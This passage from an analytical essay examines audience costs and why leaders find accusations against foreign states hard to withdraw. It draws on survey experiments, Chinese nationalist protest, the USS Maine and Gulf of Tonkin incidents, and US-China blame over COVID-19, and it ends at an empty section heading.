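Audience costs in Fearon's sense begin only with the promise, but the leader has already lost some freedom by then. Before anyone mentioned an attack, nobody expected the leader to punish a foreign state, so C was close to zero. Naming a culprit raises C. Snyder and Borghard argue that publics care about national honor whether or not their leader has made a threat. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that someone publicly invited to play chicken has already played, even if they decline. A leader who announces an attack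 makes that kind of challenge public.

Leaders do not always control this sequence, because public pressure can build before they commit themselves. In 1898, when British and French forces confronted each other at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, the British government published its hard-line diplomatic correspondence, which seemed to make it harder to back down. Snyder and Borghard point out that the public was already furious at France and that cabinet hard-liners were already demanding firmness, while the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, was inclined to be more flexible.

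For a leader who has only made an accusation, the risk of refutation takes the place of the audience cost. Suppose the leader would lose 3 points by withdrawing the charge now and 8 by being proved wrong before the election. If the chance of being proved wrong in time is 20 percent, the expected loss from standing by the charge is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 points, so the leader stands by it. If the engineers move their report forward to the month before the vote, the chance might rise to 50 percent and the expected loss to 4 points, and withdrawing becomes the better choice. A listener can therefore learn little from the leader's persistence about whether the accusation is true, because the leader may be persisting only because the report is due after the election.

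Leaders can also stop mentioning the accusation, which does them less political harm. They can't escape a deadline this way, because it arrives whether or not anyone talks about it.

### What voters punish

Tomz provided the first direct evidence of audience costs by running experiments within public opinion surveys. Participants read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. In some versions the American president stayed out of the conflict. In others the president threatened to drive out the invaders and then did nothing. People thought worse of the president who had made the empty threat, even though the outcome for the neighbor was the same. The penalty appeared under a wide range of conditions and was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, they tended to mention inconsistency, lost credibility and incompetence.

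Later researchers asked how much of that penalty comes from breaking one's word. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that some people dislike the threat itself. Suppose 60 percent of the public approves of a president who stays out, 50 percent approves of one who threatens and follows through, and 40 percent approves of one who threatens and backs down. Comparing only the first and last figures gives an audience cost of 20 points. But 10 of those points are a penalty for making and carrying out the threat, which Kertzer and Brutger call a belligerence cost, and the other 10 are for inconsistency. They conclude that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about consistency.

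*What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) argues that earlier experiments mixed up several reasons for disapproval, and attributes most of the penalty to perceived incompetence.

This matters for accusations because, even if a leader promised nothing, voters can think the leader was incompetent for accusing the wrong country, or reckless for accusing the right one in warlike language. If voters punish leaders mainly for incompetence, withdrawing a mistaken accusation could hurt a leader almost as much as dropping a threat. None of these experiments tested that directly.

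### Leaders who leave themselves a way out

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. When voters did punish a leader for backing down, they had usually wanted a hard line before the leader said anything, so their anger may have been about the policy rather than the broken threat. Experiments may exaggerate audience costs because participants have just read that the president broke a promise, while voters may hardly notice it among the rest of the news.

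Defenders of the theory reply that sensible leaders avoid threats they might have to drop, so the largest audience costs never appear in the record. That is a fair objection to measuring audience costs by counting punished leaders. But leaders who avoid binding themselves also give up the bargaining advantage that, according to the theory, comes from doing so.

Leaders seem to avoid using threats to commit themselves. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who studied crises of the twentieth century, found no leader who used a threat to create a new commitment. Warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" were far more common than threats of a particular military action. A vague warning lets a leader see how the other side reacts before deciding whether to fight.

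Snyder and Borghard also list excuses that let a leader retreat from a commitment. Most of them would work for an accusation.

| Excuse | Historical example | In the January blackout |
|---|---|---|
| The act was not the kind we warned about | Calling an opponent's missiles defensive | "The hackers were criminals, not soldiers" |
| The other side gave us something else | Germany accepting part of Cameroon in place of its claims in Morocco | The hostile state signs a fishing agreement |
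| We have already responded | Boycotting the Olympics | The leader expels two diplomats |
| We will respond later or indirectly | Raising the defense budget | The leader announces new spending on grid security |
| We are respecting a neutral opinion | Britain deferring to President Eisenhower over Suez | An international panel of engineers takes over the inquiry |

New information is another excuse, and experiments suggest it is a strong one. Snyder and Borghard describe work by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, who gave Americans scenarios in which a president made a threat and did not follow through. They found that "audience costs shrink dramatically" when the president could point to new information that made retreat prudent. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (Levy and colleagues, 2015) repeated the test and also examined leaders who promised to stay out of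 a conflict and then joined it. New information reduced the penalty in both cases, but more for leaders who backed out than for those who went in.

A leader can reduce the penalty for backing down without citing new facts. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) found that the penalty shrank when the president said that backing down was in America's interest, and that it did not depend on party loyalty.

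New information helps a leader withdraw a threat more than it helps one withdraw an accusation. A president who backs down from a threat can say that it was right when it was made but that circumstances have changed. An accusation is about a past event, such as who caused a grid failure, so new findings that clear the accused state also show that the leader spoke too soon. Citing new findings works best for a leader who cited investigators from the start and said how sure they were. It would be awkward for that leader to say, "Our engineers told us it was probably an attack, and they have now ruled that out," but it would be humiliating for a leader who had said there was no doubt.

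The Reagan administration faced a mild version of this problem in 1984, when it thought the Soviet Union was sending MiG fighter aircraft to Nicaragua. It threatened Nicaragua, then backed off after learning that no MiGs were on the way. The retreat was easier because the administration had warned about something it expected to happen, so it could treat the absence of the aircraft as good news. A leader who has blamed a foreign state for a harm that already happened has no such news to announce.

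### Protest and threats in China

Fearon's theory implies that leaders who do not answer to voters will find it harder to make believable threats. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that autocrats can also commit themselves to a firm position by letting people protest against a foreign country. A nationalist crowd can turn on its own government if the government looks weak, and breaking up a patriotic protest is risky and politically damaging. Allowing one therefore signals to foreign governments that concessions would be dangerous for the leader, while preventing one suggests there is room for a deal.

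Two crises with the United States illustrate the difference. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it had hit the wrong building. Beijing rejected this explanation and let crowds gather at the American embassy, where they threw stones. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter jet collided near the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. Beijing again blamed the United States, but this time it kept protesters off the streets and released the American crew after 11 days.

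The Belgrade bombing resembles an ambiguous disaster in that people disagreed about whether it was an accident, although everyone knew whose bombs had hit the embassy. Once crowds had gathered to protest what they thought was a deliberate attack, Chinese leaders would have found it hard to accept the American explanation, even if they had privately found it convincing.

Survey experiments suggest that Chinese citizens penalize empty threats. Li and Chen (2018) tested 5,375 Chinese adults and found substantial disapproval of the government when it failed to follow through on threats and commitments. Respondents worried about damage to China's international reputation, as Tomz found among Americans. They could not vote the government out, but they described several other ways of expressing their disapproval.

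Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, found a limit to this. In two experiments about China's territorial and maritime disputes, people disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened to use force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing. A Chinese leader could therefore gain approval by threatening a foreign power vaguely, but lose it by explicitly threatening force and then not using it. An accusation without a threat is closer to bluster than to an explicit threat.

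### How Chinese leaders could back down

Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested ways of retreating from a confrontation. In a 2015 survey experiment, they presented Chinese citizens with a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan in which China's leader made concessions. Approval was higher than for concessions with no such explanation if the leader did any of the following:

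- promised economic sanctions instead of force
- described China as a peaceful nation
- pointed to the cost of conflict for China's development
- accepted mediation by the United Nations

Approval fell below the level for unexplained concessions only when the leader backed down in the face of American military threats, and the drop was especially pronounced among nationalists and hawks. Quek and Johnston warn that an American attempt to force China to retreat could make it even harder for Chinese leaders to do so.

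If other publics react as this one did, threatening consequences unless a false accusation is retracted makes it harder for the accuser to retract it, because doing so would look like giving in. The threat is a natural response, but the accused state might do better to propose a joint inquiry and let the accuser defer to its findings.

### Whether nationalist opinion constrains leaders or comes from them

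Governments often say that public anger leaves them no choice. A government that controls the newspapers and decides which protests can go ahead has obvious ways to create the anger it then cites. The contrast between 1999 and 2001 shows how much control Beijing has over whether angry people can protest. Chubb (2023), in *Authoritarian Propaganda Campaigns on Foreign Affairs*, considers four motives authoritarian states might have for publicizing foreign incidents that embarrass them: to mobilize supporters, threaten foreigners, divert attention or pacify the public. Only the motive of threatening foreigners depends on foreigners believing that public anger limits the government.

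Beijing cannot simply turn public opinion on and off at will, either. *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation on Chinese public opinion, finds that people weigh the likely results of a conflict and that their support for hawkish policies can fade. It also finds that nationalism during the 2012 dispute with Japan over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan calls the Senkakus, reduced Chinese imports and direct investment from Japan. Popular anger can therefore serve as an informal sanction, but Chinese companies and workers bear part of the cost.

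The two views are compatible if timing matters. A government has the most influence over opinion before it makes an accusation, when people know little and hear mainly what officials tell them. Li and Chen's results suggest that people then hold the government to what it said. Quek and Johnston's results suggest that it can still persuade many of them to accept a retreat if it offers a reason they respect. Public opinion would then limit how leaders can explain backing down more than whether they can back down.

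This evidence calls for caution. The China Leadership Monitor estimates that roughly 10 percent of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes in surveys. A hypothetical crisis is also calmer than a real one. Foreign governments, meanwhile, have to guess what the anger means. According to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, observers could read a wave of outrage encouraged by the Chinese state as a sign of resolve, a bluff, a diversion from problems at home or a symptom of infighting.

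American leaders do not control the press, but they too help shape the public opinion they face. The experiments on cyberattacks found that Americans' willingness to retaliate depends on who makes the accusation.

### What recent surveys found

Recent polls suggest that Chinese opinion is firm but not warlike. China Focus' *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026) reports that, when asked about hypothetical deals in which China would back down on its South China Sea claims, a plurality supported negotiating if the Philippines reduced its military cooperation with the United States. Only 28 percent supported sending troops to help Russia in Ukraine, and 44 percent opposed it.

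Chinese attitudes to the United States were tougher on trade. In China Focus' survey *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade*, conducted during the renewed tariffs that began in 2025, people chose how China should respond to continued American restrictions on chip exports. Forty percent preferred limiting exports of rare earths, the metals used in many electronic products, 35 percent preferred investing more in China's own chip industry, and only 4 percent chose direct negotiations. China Focus nevertheless describes the Chinese public as "ready to deal but not back down", which matches Quek and Johnston's finding that people accept concessions more easily when their leader does not seem to be yielding to American pressure.

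The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* (2025) cites an earlier report by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, which found that American views of China had hit an all-time low. Such hostility makes an accusation easier to believe. But people can dislike China and still not want a confrontation with it, so the finding does not show how many Americans would punish a president for withdrawing an accusation.

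### Which accusations bind a leader

A leader can most easily drop an accusation if it came from a spokesperson who named no state or expressed some doubt, and who promised no response. If the leader in the January blackout says that investigators are looking at possible foreign involvement, people will soon forget the statement once the power is back. A warning of "consequences" is only slightly more binding, because the leader can expel two diplomats and call the matter closed. Weiss and Dafoe's results suggest that some publics will like the tough talk anyway.

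An accusation is much harder to withdraw when the leader makes it in person, claims certainty and promises a specific punishment by a set date. It is hardest to withdraw if the public already wanted a confrontation, because a leader who backs down then disappoints people over the policy as well as the broken promise. A rival is the most likely target of such an accusation because voters already distrust it, so the accusations that voters most readily believe may also be among the hardest to withdraw.

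Some accusations become hard to withdraw because of how other people respond to them. The accused state may recall its ambassador, parliament may pass sanctions, and families of people who froze to death may sue for compensation. The leader can stop repeating the accusation, but ending the sanctions would take a vote, and someone would ask during the debate whether the accusation had been true.

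## Accidents treated as attacks: the USS Maine and the Gulf of Tonkin

In 1898 the United States went to war with Spain after a naval court blamed a mine for the explosion on the USS Maine, which was probably an accident. In 1964 it bombed North Vietnam in response to a reported attack on two American destroyers that never took place. The best evidence against each accusation became public only after the president in office at the time had died.

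False accusations can come about in different ways:

- deception, in which accusers do not believe the charge or hide facts that would weaken it
- honest error, in which they misread the evidence and would have done so even with nothing to gain
- motivated reading, in which they believe the charge, but only because they wanted to and so went easy on the evidence for it

### The explosion in Havana

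In January 1898, while Cubans were fighting for independence from Spain, President William McKinley sent the battleship *Maine* to Havana to protect American interests. It exploded in the harbor on the evening of February 15, killing 266 of its 354 officers and men. *How the Battleship Maine Was Destroyed* (Rickover, 1976) reconstructs what officials knew and said over the following weeks. That night the ship's captain, Charles Sigsbee, asked Washington to have the public withhold judgment until he could report further. Two days later he cabled that a mine had probably destroyed the ship, though he admitted he was guessing. He had a reason to prefer that explanation, because he would have to answer for an accident on board.

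Navy Secretary John Long noticed that people in Washington were taking sides before anyone had technical evidence. Those who wanted to stay out of Cuba thought the explosion was an accident, and those who wanted to intervene blamed the Spanish. Most naval officers the *Washington Evening Star* surveyed thought it was an accident. Philip Alger, the Navy's leading ordnance expert, told the paper that he knew of no mine that had ever set off a ship's ammunition, whereas coal bunker fires were a familiar danger. Theodore Roosevelt, then Long's deputy, complained that Alger was taking the "Spanish side."

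Spain asked for a joint investigation, but the United States refused, so each country ran its own. Three Spanish officers circled the wreck in a small boat, and by February 20 their inquiry had concluded that the explosion came from inside. The Spanish later pointed out that nobody had seen a column of water or dead fish, both common after an underwater explosion. But their inquiry was hardly impartial, since a minister in Madrid had already told Cuba's governor to collect every fact that would clear Spain.

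The American court consisted of three naval officers, and a former second-in-command of the *Maine* served as judge advocate, a role similar to a lawyer's. Divers examined the wreck by touch in filthy water and described what they felt. The most puzzling damage was to the keel, which had bent upward into an inverted V. The court asked only one officer with expertise in explosives whether a blast inside the ship could have done this, and he found it hard to imagine. It did not call Alger or the president of the American Chemical Society, an authority on explosives who had offered to help. On March 21 the members signed a finding that a mine had exploded under the ship, but they did not say who had put it there.

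Few Americans paid much attention to that omission, according to History Matters. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then asked naval officers who had not read the full report what had sunk the ship. One of them, Royal Bradford, who ran the bureau that had supplied the *Maine*'s coal, said he had no doubt that it was a mine.

### A reluctant president

McKinley did not accuse Spain of planting a mine in either of his messages to Congress about the *Maine*. He waited more than five weeks for the court's report, and when he passed it on he asked for "deliberate consideration." But he used the finding to put pressure on Spain, and by the end of March he was demanding independence for Cuba. On April 11 he asked Congress for authority to use force. He held Spain responsible whether or not a Spaniard had set off a mine, arguing that the explosion showed Spain could not keep a visiting ship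 safe in its own harbor.

Congress had voted unanimously for $50 million in defense spending on March 8 and 9, almost two weeks before the court signed its finding. Sensational newspapers described ways Spaniards might have sunk the ship. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who was trying to support McKinley, thought the Republicans faced disaster at the next election unless the president acted. McKinley therefore had more to gain from giving in to the public's anger than from stirring it up. The Navy gained more directly from the finding, because an accident would have raised questions about why it stored gunpowder next to coal.

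### What sank the ship

In 1911 Army engineers built a dam around the wreck and pumped out the water so that a new Navy board could examine it. The board rejected the earlier court's main evidence, concluding that gunpowder exploding inside the ship could explain the bent keel. But it found bottom plates folded inward about 45 feet farther back and decided that a mine had exploded there instead.

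Rickover, a Navy admiral, later asked two Navy specialists in explosions and ship structures to study the photographs from 1911. The specialists found none of the tearing in the folded plates that they would have expected from a mine. They concluded that the ammunition had exploded from an internal cause, most likely a fire in the coal bunker beside it.

A study commissioned by *National Geographic* in 1998 reopened the question. According to *Analysis of Theories on How the U.S.S. Maine Was Lost*, the study found that a large, undetected coal fire could in theory have heated the ammunition enough to explode. The paper objects that no such fire has ever blown up a warship. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Remember the Maine! To Hell with Spain!* mentions computer analysis suggesting that a mine could have set off the ammunition without a very large charge.

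The 1898 court's report, reproduced by the Naval History and Heritage Command, ruled out a coal fire because an engineer had inspected the bunker that day and the fire alarms worked. Rickover answers that a fire had time to start and spread in the nearly 12 hours after the inspection. Alger had also described a bunker fire on another American ship, the *Cincinnati*, that ignited wooden boxes inside a magazine. An accident is still more likely, but nobody has ruled out a mine.

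Even proof of a mine would not have shown that the Spanish government was guilty. Macmillan's *Did Terrorists Sink the Maine?* reports that a 1995 study blamed a homemade mine laid by extremist followers of Spain's former commander in Cuba. Within two weeks of the explosion, the American consul general in Havana told Washington he was almost certain that a mine had caused it and that the Spanish government was innocent. Spanish officials also had little reason to want a war they expected to lose. One of Spain's best cruisers was on its way to New York for a friendly visit when the *Maine* blew up.

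### How far the explosion caused the war

Since the summer of 1897, the United States had been pressing Spain to end the fighting in Cuba, and McKinley's final demands were about Cuba, not the ship. Spain announced a ceasefire the day before his April message, but it had not accepted Cuban independence. The two countries could easily have gone to war over independence even if the Maine had not exploded.

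But the explosion left much less time for a settlement. Spain had granted Cuba limited self-government only a few months earlier, and it was too soon to know whether this would work. Rickover thinks the sinking released feelings that already existed, and that a finding of accident or unknown cause would have given peace a slim chance. The evidence supports the claim that the explosion made the war come sooner, but not that the war depended on it.

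### A real attack and an imagined one

In the summer of 1964, the United States was helping South Vietnam raid North Vietnam's coast, while the destroyer *Maddox* patrolled nearby to intercept North Vietnamese communications. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, Hanyok used the intercepts to reconstruct what followed. He was a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which was responsible for this kind of intelligence.

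On August 2, two days after a raid on a nearby island, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the *Maddox*. The destroyer fired first, as a warning, although President Lyndon Johnson's administration said the North Vietnamese had fired first. A single bullet hit the ship, and nobody on board was hurt. Johnson sent a protest but ordered no reprisal. Intercepts showed the boats had received conflicting orders, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought a local commander might have acted on impulse.

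Two days later the *Maddox* and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported another attack. It was night in the Gulf of Tonkin but morning in Washington.

| August 4, Eastern Standard Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:40 a.m. | A warning of a possible attack reaches Washington |
| 9:40 a.m. | The destroyers open fire, just as a listening post reports that the only torpedo boat named in the warning needs a tow |
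| 11:35 a.m. | The action ends |
| Early afternoon | Captain John Herrick, commanding the two ships, reports doubts about the attack |
| By 2:00 p.m. | Johnson has approved air strikes |
| 2:33 p.m. | The NSA issues a translation that seems to confirm the attack |
| Just before 5:00 p.m. | McNamara and the military chiefs meet, and conclude that the attack happened |
| 10:30 p.m. | The first American aircraft take off |

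The warning came from Marines at a listening post in South Vietnam, who took an intercepted message for an order to attack. The Vietnamese phrase they translated as "military operations" can also mean a long journey. A Navy station in the Philippines thought the same message was about refueling, which was nearly right, since the North Vietnamese were salvaging the two boats damaged on August 2.

The crews therefore expected an attack, and in the dark and bad weather they thought they were under one. The *Turner Joy* fired more than 300 rounds at radar contacts that kept appearing and vanishing. Sonar operators reported more than two dozen torpedoes, but officers eventually realized that the sounds came from their own ships' propellers during sharp turns. Pilots overhead could see the two destroyers and their wakes, but no other boats. Herrick reported that the "entire action leaves many doubts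 except for apparent attempted ambush at beginning," and suggested searching for wreckage in the morning.

The NSA's translation seemed to settle these doubts. In it, the North Vietnamese reported that they had shot down two planes and "sacrificed two ships." But the Navy station's version had "two comrades" instead of "two ships." Hanyok found that the NSA had joined two separate messages, and that the part about losses probably referred to the battle on August 2. The North Vietnamese had also logged the message only an hour after the destroyers opened fire, too early for a report on the whole supposed battle. The original Vietnamese text is missing, so nobody knows why the two translations differ.

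Johnson approved the strikes before the NSA issued this translation, so it cannot have been his original reason for them. It mattered because it gave McNamara and the military chiefs an answer to the doubts reported from the scene while they could still have called off the strikes.

### What Johnson gained

In June, Johnson's staff had prepared a resolution that would let him use force in Southeast Asia, but he set it aside because he wanted to look moderate in an election year. After August 4, Congress passed a similar resolution, which Johnson told an aide was "like Grandma's nightshirt. It covers everything." The House vote was unanimous, and only two senators voted against it.

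Johnson faced an election in three months, and his opponent, Senator Barry Goldwater, was a hawk who could have exploited any hesitation. Polls by Louis Harris put approval of Johnson's handling of Vietnam at 42 percent before the strikes and 72 percent after. Presidents usually gain far less from a limited use of force, although the question covered only Vietnam. Johnson was already well ahead of Goldwater, so he probably did not need the boost to win.

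### Deception, error or motivated reading

The Marines' warning looks like an honest error. They had an incomplete message with an ambiguous phrase, and the same navy had attacked the same ship two days before. The crews' mistakes were honest too, because they had reason to believe the warning.

Motivated reading better describes what the NSA did next. When it became clear that the boats in the warning could not have attacked, its analysts suggested that boats from another base had done so. Hanyok calculated that no boat from that base could have arrived in time. An NSA chronology that October used six of 59 relevant intelligence reports, and all six seemed to show hostile intent. Hanyok calls the agency's reporting "deliberately skewed," but he found no sign that anyone had invented evidence or given in to White House pressure. He thinks the staff believed in the attack and explained away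 whatever contradicted it.

Louis Giles, the NSA's director of policy, disputed this in *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He agreed that no attack took place but argued that the agency had shared its intercepts widely and had told officials about its doubts, including the one about "comrades." Johnson's memoirs support him on that point. Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, replied that analysts had still let speculation override intercepts showing that the suspected boats were under repair. Giles addresses what officials could have found out better than what the agency's summaries told them.

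The strongest evidence of deception concerns the raids. McNamara assured the Senate that the Navy's activities had no connection with South Vietnamese attacks. The raids and the patrol had separate commanders, but the patrol was collecting information that the raids' planners could use. Officials also did not mention that another raid was under way on the night of August 4. The denial and the omission made North Vietnam look like an unprovoked aggressor, but they do not show that officials knew the second attack was imaginary. A few days later, Johnson joked that the sailors had been "shooting at flying fish." He evidently had doubts by then, but the joke does not show what he believed when he ordered the strikes.

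The record suggests that the U.S. Navy interpreted the evidence about the *Maine* to fit the conclusion it wanted. Rickover doubts that any inquiry would have blamed a mine if the same damage had occurred in an American or friendly port. When the French battleship *Jena* blew up at home in 1907, with no enemy at hand to suspect, the French investigated far more thoroughly than the U.S. Navy had.

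But honest error could explain much of the 1898 finding, because the Navy knew little about how explosions damage steel ships. The 1911 board also blamed a mine, when there was no danger of war. Rickover suggests its members may have been unwilling to say the country had fought over a mistake, though he admits this is speculation.

### Different pressures, similar mistakes

McKinley was responding to a public and a Congress that had largely made up their minds. In 1964 the public knew almost nothing until Johnson told it, and Congress had to rely on the administration's account. Waiting would have helped Johnson, since a morning's search might have shown that there was no wreckage. McKinley did wait, but for an investigation by the Navy, which might itself have been to blame for the disaster. In the January blackout, a leader could avoid Johnson's mistake by waiting for the engineers' findings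 and still repeat McKinley's if the engineers worked for the grid company.

### The accusations nobody remembers

These cases are famous because the accusations turned out to be doubtful or false and wars followed. Correct accusations attract less attention, and accusations that leaders decide not to make may leave no public trace. Suppose leaders accuse a rival after 100 unclear incidents and are right in 90 of them. If historians write about all ten false accusations but only ten of the true ones, their readers will think leaders are wrong half the time.

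In a lesser-known Gulf of Tonkin incident on September 18, 1964, the crews of two other American destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. The military again prepared to retaliate, but this time it searched for debris the next morning and found none, and Johnson ordered no strikes. The election was less than seven weeks away, so he could still have gained from looking tough. But he already had the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, and he may have learned from the August incident.

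Some false accusations must also have escaped notice, which would make leaders look more reliable than they are. Hanyok finished his study in 2001, but the public saw it only in 2005, after a researcher requested it and *The New York Times* reported that senior NSA officials were trying to block its release. According to the National Security Archive, the officials feared comparisons with the faulty intelligence used to justify the war in Iraq. Few disputed incidents get this much scrutiny, and fewer leave a wreck that investigators can raise.

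Because these two cases were chosen for their fame, they cannot be used to estimate how often leaders blame a rival wrongly, or how much their incentives increase the risk. They do show that a government can make a serious mistake without anyone fabricating evidence. They also show how low the risk of being refuted can be. The Senate did not hold hearings on the Tonkin evidence until 1968, more than three years after Johnson won the election, and McKinley had died before anyone pumped the water away from the *Maine*.

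## The COVID-19 accusations between Washington and Beijing

Seven years after COVID-19 appeared in the Chinese city of Wuhan, nobody has established where the virus came from, whereas investigators eventually worked out most of what happened in the Gulf of Tonkin. The Chinese and American governments both made early mistakes that led to deaths, and each later accused the other. Those mistakes gave them a motive to do so wherever the virus came from.

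### From praise to accusation

On January 24, 2020, the day after Wuhan went into lockdown, President Trump thanked China's president, Xi Jinping, on Twitter and praised China's "efforts and transparency". He had struck a trade deal with China days before, as Mother Jones' *A Year Ago Today, Trump Said COVID Would “All Work Out Well”* (2021) points out. In February he was still telling crowds that Xi was working very hard, according to Michigan Public's *A Timeline Of Coronavirus Comments From President Trump And WHO* (2020).

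Chinese state media at first argued against conspiracy theories. On February 10, the foreign-language broadcaster CGTN published a video rejecting claims that the virus was man-made or had escaped from a Wuhan laboratory. *Virality Project (China)*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, traces how the message then changed. On February 22, the *Global Times*, a nationalist state tabloid, questioned whether the virus came from Wuhan's Huanan seafood market. A day later it repeated social media speculation that American participants in the Military World Games, held in Wuhan the previous October, had brought the virus with them. Some American politicians were speculating too, including Senator Tom Cotton, who had been promoting unsupported theories about the virus's origin since late January.

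On March 12, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian tweeted that the US Army might have brought the epidemic to Wuhan. He attached a clip of the head of the US Centers for Disease Control saying that some Americans who died of COVID-19 might not have been tested, but this is not evidence that soldiers carried the virus to Wuhan. The US government summoned the Chinese ambassador, Cui Tiankai, who later publicly disavowed the theory.

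Trump's first response was mild. On March 13 he praised Beijing's data sharing and said Zhao's claim did not reflect his own talks with Xi, according to ABC News' *US-China tensions intensify over comments American military might have brought coronavirus*. Three days later he tweeted about the "Chinese Virus", and the next day he told reporters that he was responding to the false claim about the army.

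On April 7 Trump called the World Health Organization (WHO) "China-centric," and a week later he halted its American funding. On April 30 he said he had seen evidence linking the virus to a Wuhan laboratory but gave no details, as *Indo-Pacific Order and Japan–India Relations in the Midst of COVID-19* recounts. His claim went further than his own intelligence agencies would go. The office that oversees them said the same day that they were still examining whether the outbreak began with infected animals or a laboratory accident. In late May Trump announced that the United States would leave the WHO. President Joe Biden reversed the decision in January 2021, and Trump ordered a new withdrawal in January 2025.

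### A memo about what to say

On April 17, 2020, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee circulated a 57-page memo by a consulting firm. Documents like this, which show why politicians make an accusation, rarely become public so soon. Isenstadt (2020), in *‘Don’t defend Trump’*, reported the memo's main lines of attack: China had caused the pandemic through a cover-up, Democrats were soft on China, and Republicans would push for sanctions.

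*'Don't defend Trump, attack China'* (Connolly, 2020) reports that candidates were to attack China if a reporter asked whether the crisis was Trump's fault, and to defend only his restrictions on travel from there. *Sullivan picks up on GOP campaign memo to attack China* (Cole) quotes a suggested explanation for American delays: officials "acted late" because China had lied about the virus.

The memo is strong evidence that its writers wanted to talk about China instead of Trump's record, but it does not show that they thought the charges were false. Some charges were better supported than others. Chinese authorities had suppressed early warnings, but the memo also encouraged candidates to call a laboratory accident "likely" when intelligence analysts had reached no such conclusion.

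The memo did not come from the White House either. The committee said it sent such documents routinely, and Trump's campaign warned that candidates who failed to defend him would suffer for it, according to The Week's *Trump campaign slams Senate GOP for memo advising candidates 'don't defend Trump'*. But the campaign was making a similar argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported in May that the campaign and its allies were spending millions on advertisements that portrayed Biden as soft on China.

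Biden's campaign replied that Trump was the one who had been soft on China. Christensen (2020), in *A Modern Tragedy?*, notes that Biden's supporters even criticized Trump for letting protective masks go to China, which gave Trump reason to expect that Democrats might treat any future cooperation as a betrayal. Voters mostly heard an argument over who was tougher on Beijing rather than a challenge to the accusations.

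Within two days of the news about the memo, the state-run *China Daily* had published *Republican memo reveals anti-China scheme over COVID-19* (2020). Beijing had been complaining that American politicians were using China as a scapegoat, and it could now quote the memo's instructions to them.

### Whether the accusations followed trouble at home

If leaders blame a rival to protect themselves, their accusations should grow as they come under more pressure at home. The table compares accusations with domestic pressure during the first four months of 2020.

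| 2020 | Beijing's trouble at home | Beijing's line abroad | Trump's trouble at home | Trump's line on China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | Suppressed warnings, lockdown of Wuhan | Defends its response | Few known cases | Thanks Xi |
| February | Anger over the death of a doctor whom police had silenced | Rejects conspiracy theories, then questions where the virus began | Few known cases, but little testing | Praises Xi |
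| March | Outbreak receding | Zhao accuses the US Army | Rapid spread, shutdowns | Praises data sharing, then says "Chinese virus" |
| April | New cases low | Hints at trade penalties for Australia, which wanted an inquiry | Tens of thousands of deaths, falling approval of his response | Halts WHO funding, points to a Wuhan laboratory |

Trump's accusations fit the prediction fairly well. He played down the virus while few Americans seemed to have it, then began blaming others once nobody could call it minor. Hood's "staged retreat" predicts this order. By then his government could be blamed for several failures. Christensen describes lost weeks, false assurances that anyone could get a test, and state governors competing with one another for medical equipment.

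Zhao's tweet, which Trump gave as his reason, is another possible explanation for the "Chinese virus" label. But it does not explain Trump's attack on the WHO, which had accused nobody. The WHO had made real mistakes. In mid-January it repeated a Chinese finding of no clear evidence that the virus spread between people, and it later advised against travel restrictions. But that advice was already public on February 24, when Trump tweeted that the WHO had been "working hard and very smart". The biggest change between that tweet and his attack six weeks later was the damage the virus had done in the United States. Christensen adds that a faster WHO warning would probably have made little difference there, because the Trump administration dismissed the danger even after it became clear.

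China's accusations fit less well. The leadership was most exposed in early February, when Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor whom police had reprimanded for spreading rumors, died of the disease. Beijing responded by dismissing lower-level officials, which largely shielded the top leaders, according to Loh and Loke in *COVID-19 and the International Politics of Blame*. Zhao accused the US Army five weeks after Li's death, when China's outbreak was receding but foreign criticism was growing. The timing suggests he was answering critics abroad more than calming anger at home.

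But the two motives are hard to separate. The *Global Times* began to question the virus's origin only about two weeks after Li died. China blocks Twitter, but a hashtag about Zhao's tweets had been read more than 4.7 million times on Weibo, a Chinese equivalent, by noon the next day, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese foreign ministry spokesman tweets claim US military brought coronavirus to Wuhan*. Many Weibo users praised him. Loh and Loke argue that such combativeness showed Chinese citizens a government standing up to foreign bullying, while drawing attention away from its early failures.

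Hua Chunying, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, later hinted repeatedly that the outbreak was connected to Fort Detrick, a US Army research base in Maryland. *Somewhere I belong?* describes these hints as a reply to American claims about the Wuhan laboratory. Beijing's campaign about the base was most intense in the summer of 2021, shortly after Biden gave intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the virus's origin and the WHO proposed audits of laboratories in Wuhan. The *Global Times* promoted a petition for an investigation of Fort Detrick and claimed 25 million signatures. China had few infections compared with other countries, so foreign pressure again explains the timing better than domestic trouble does.

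Trump accused China himself, while Xi mostly left accusations to others. Xi's approach made it easy for Beijing to back down, since an ambassador could disown a spokesman's tweet. *Constructing national identity in public health crises* finds that China's leaders tended to avoid direct accusations in multilateral settings and to call for cooperation instead.

### Whom people blamed

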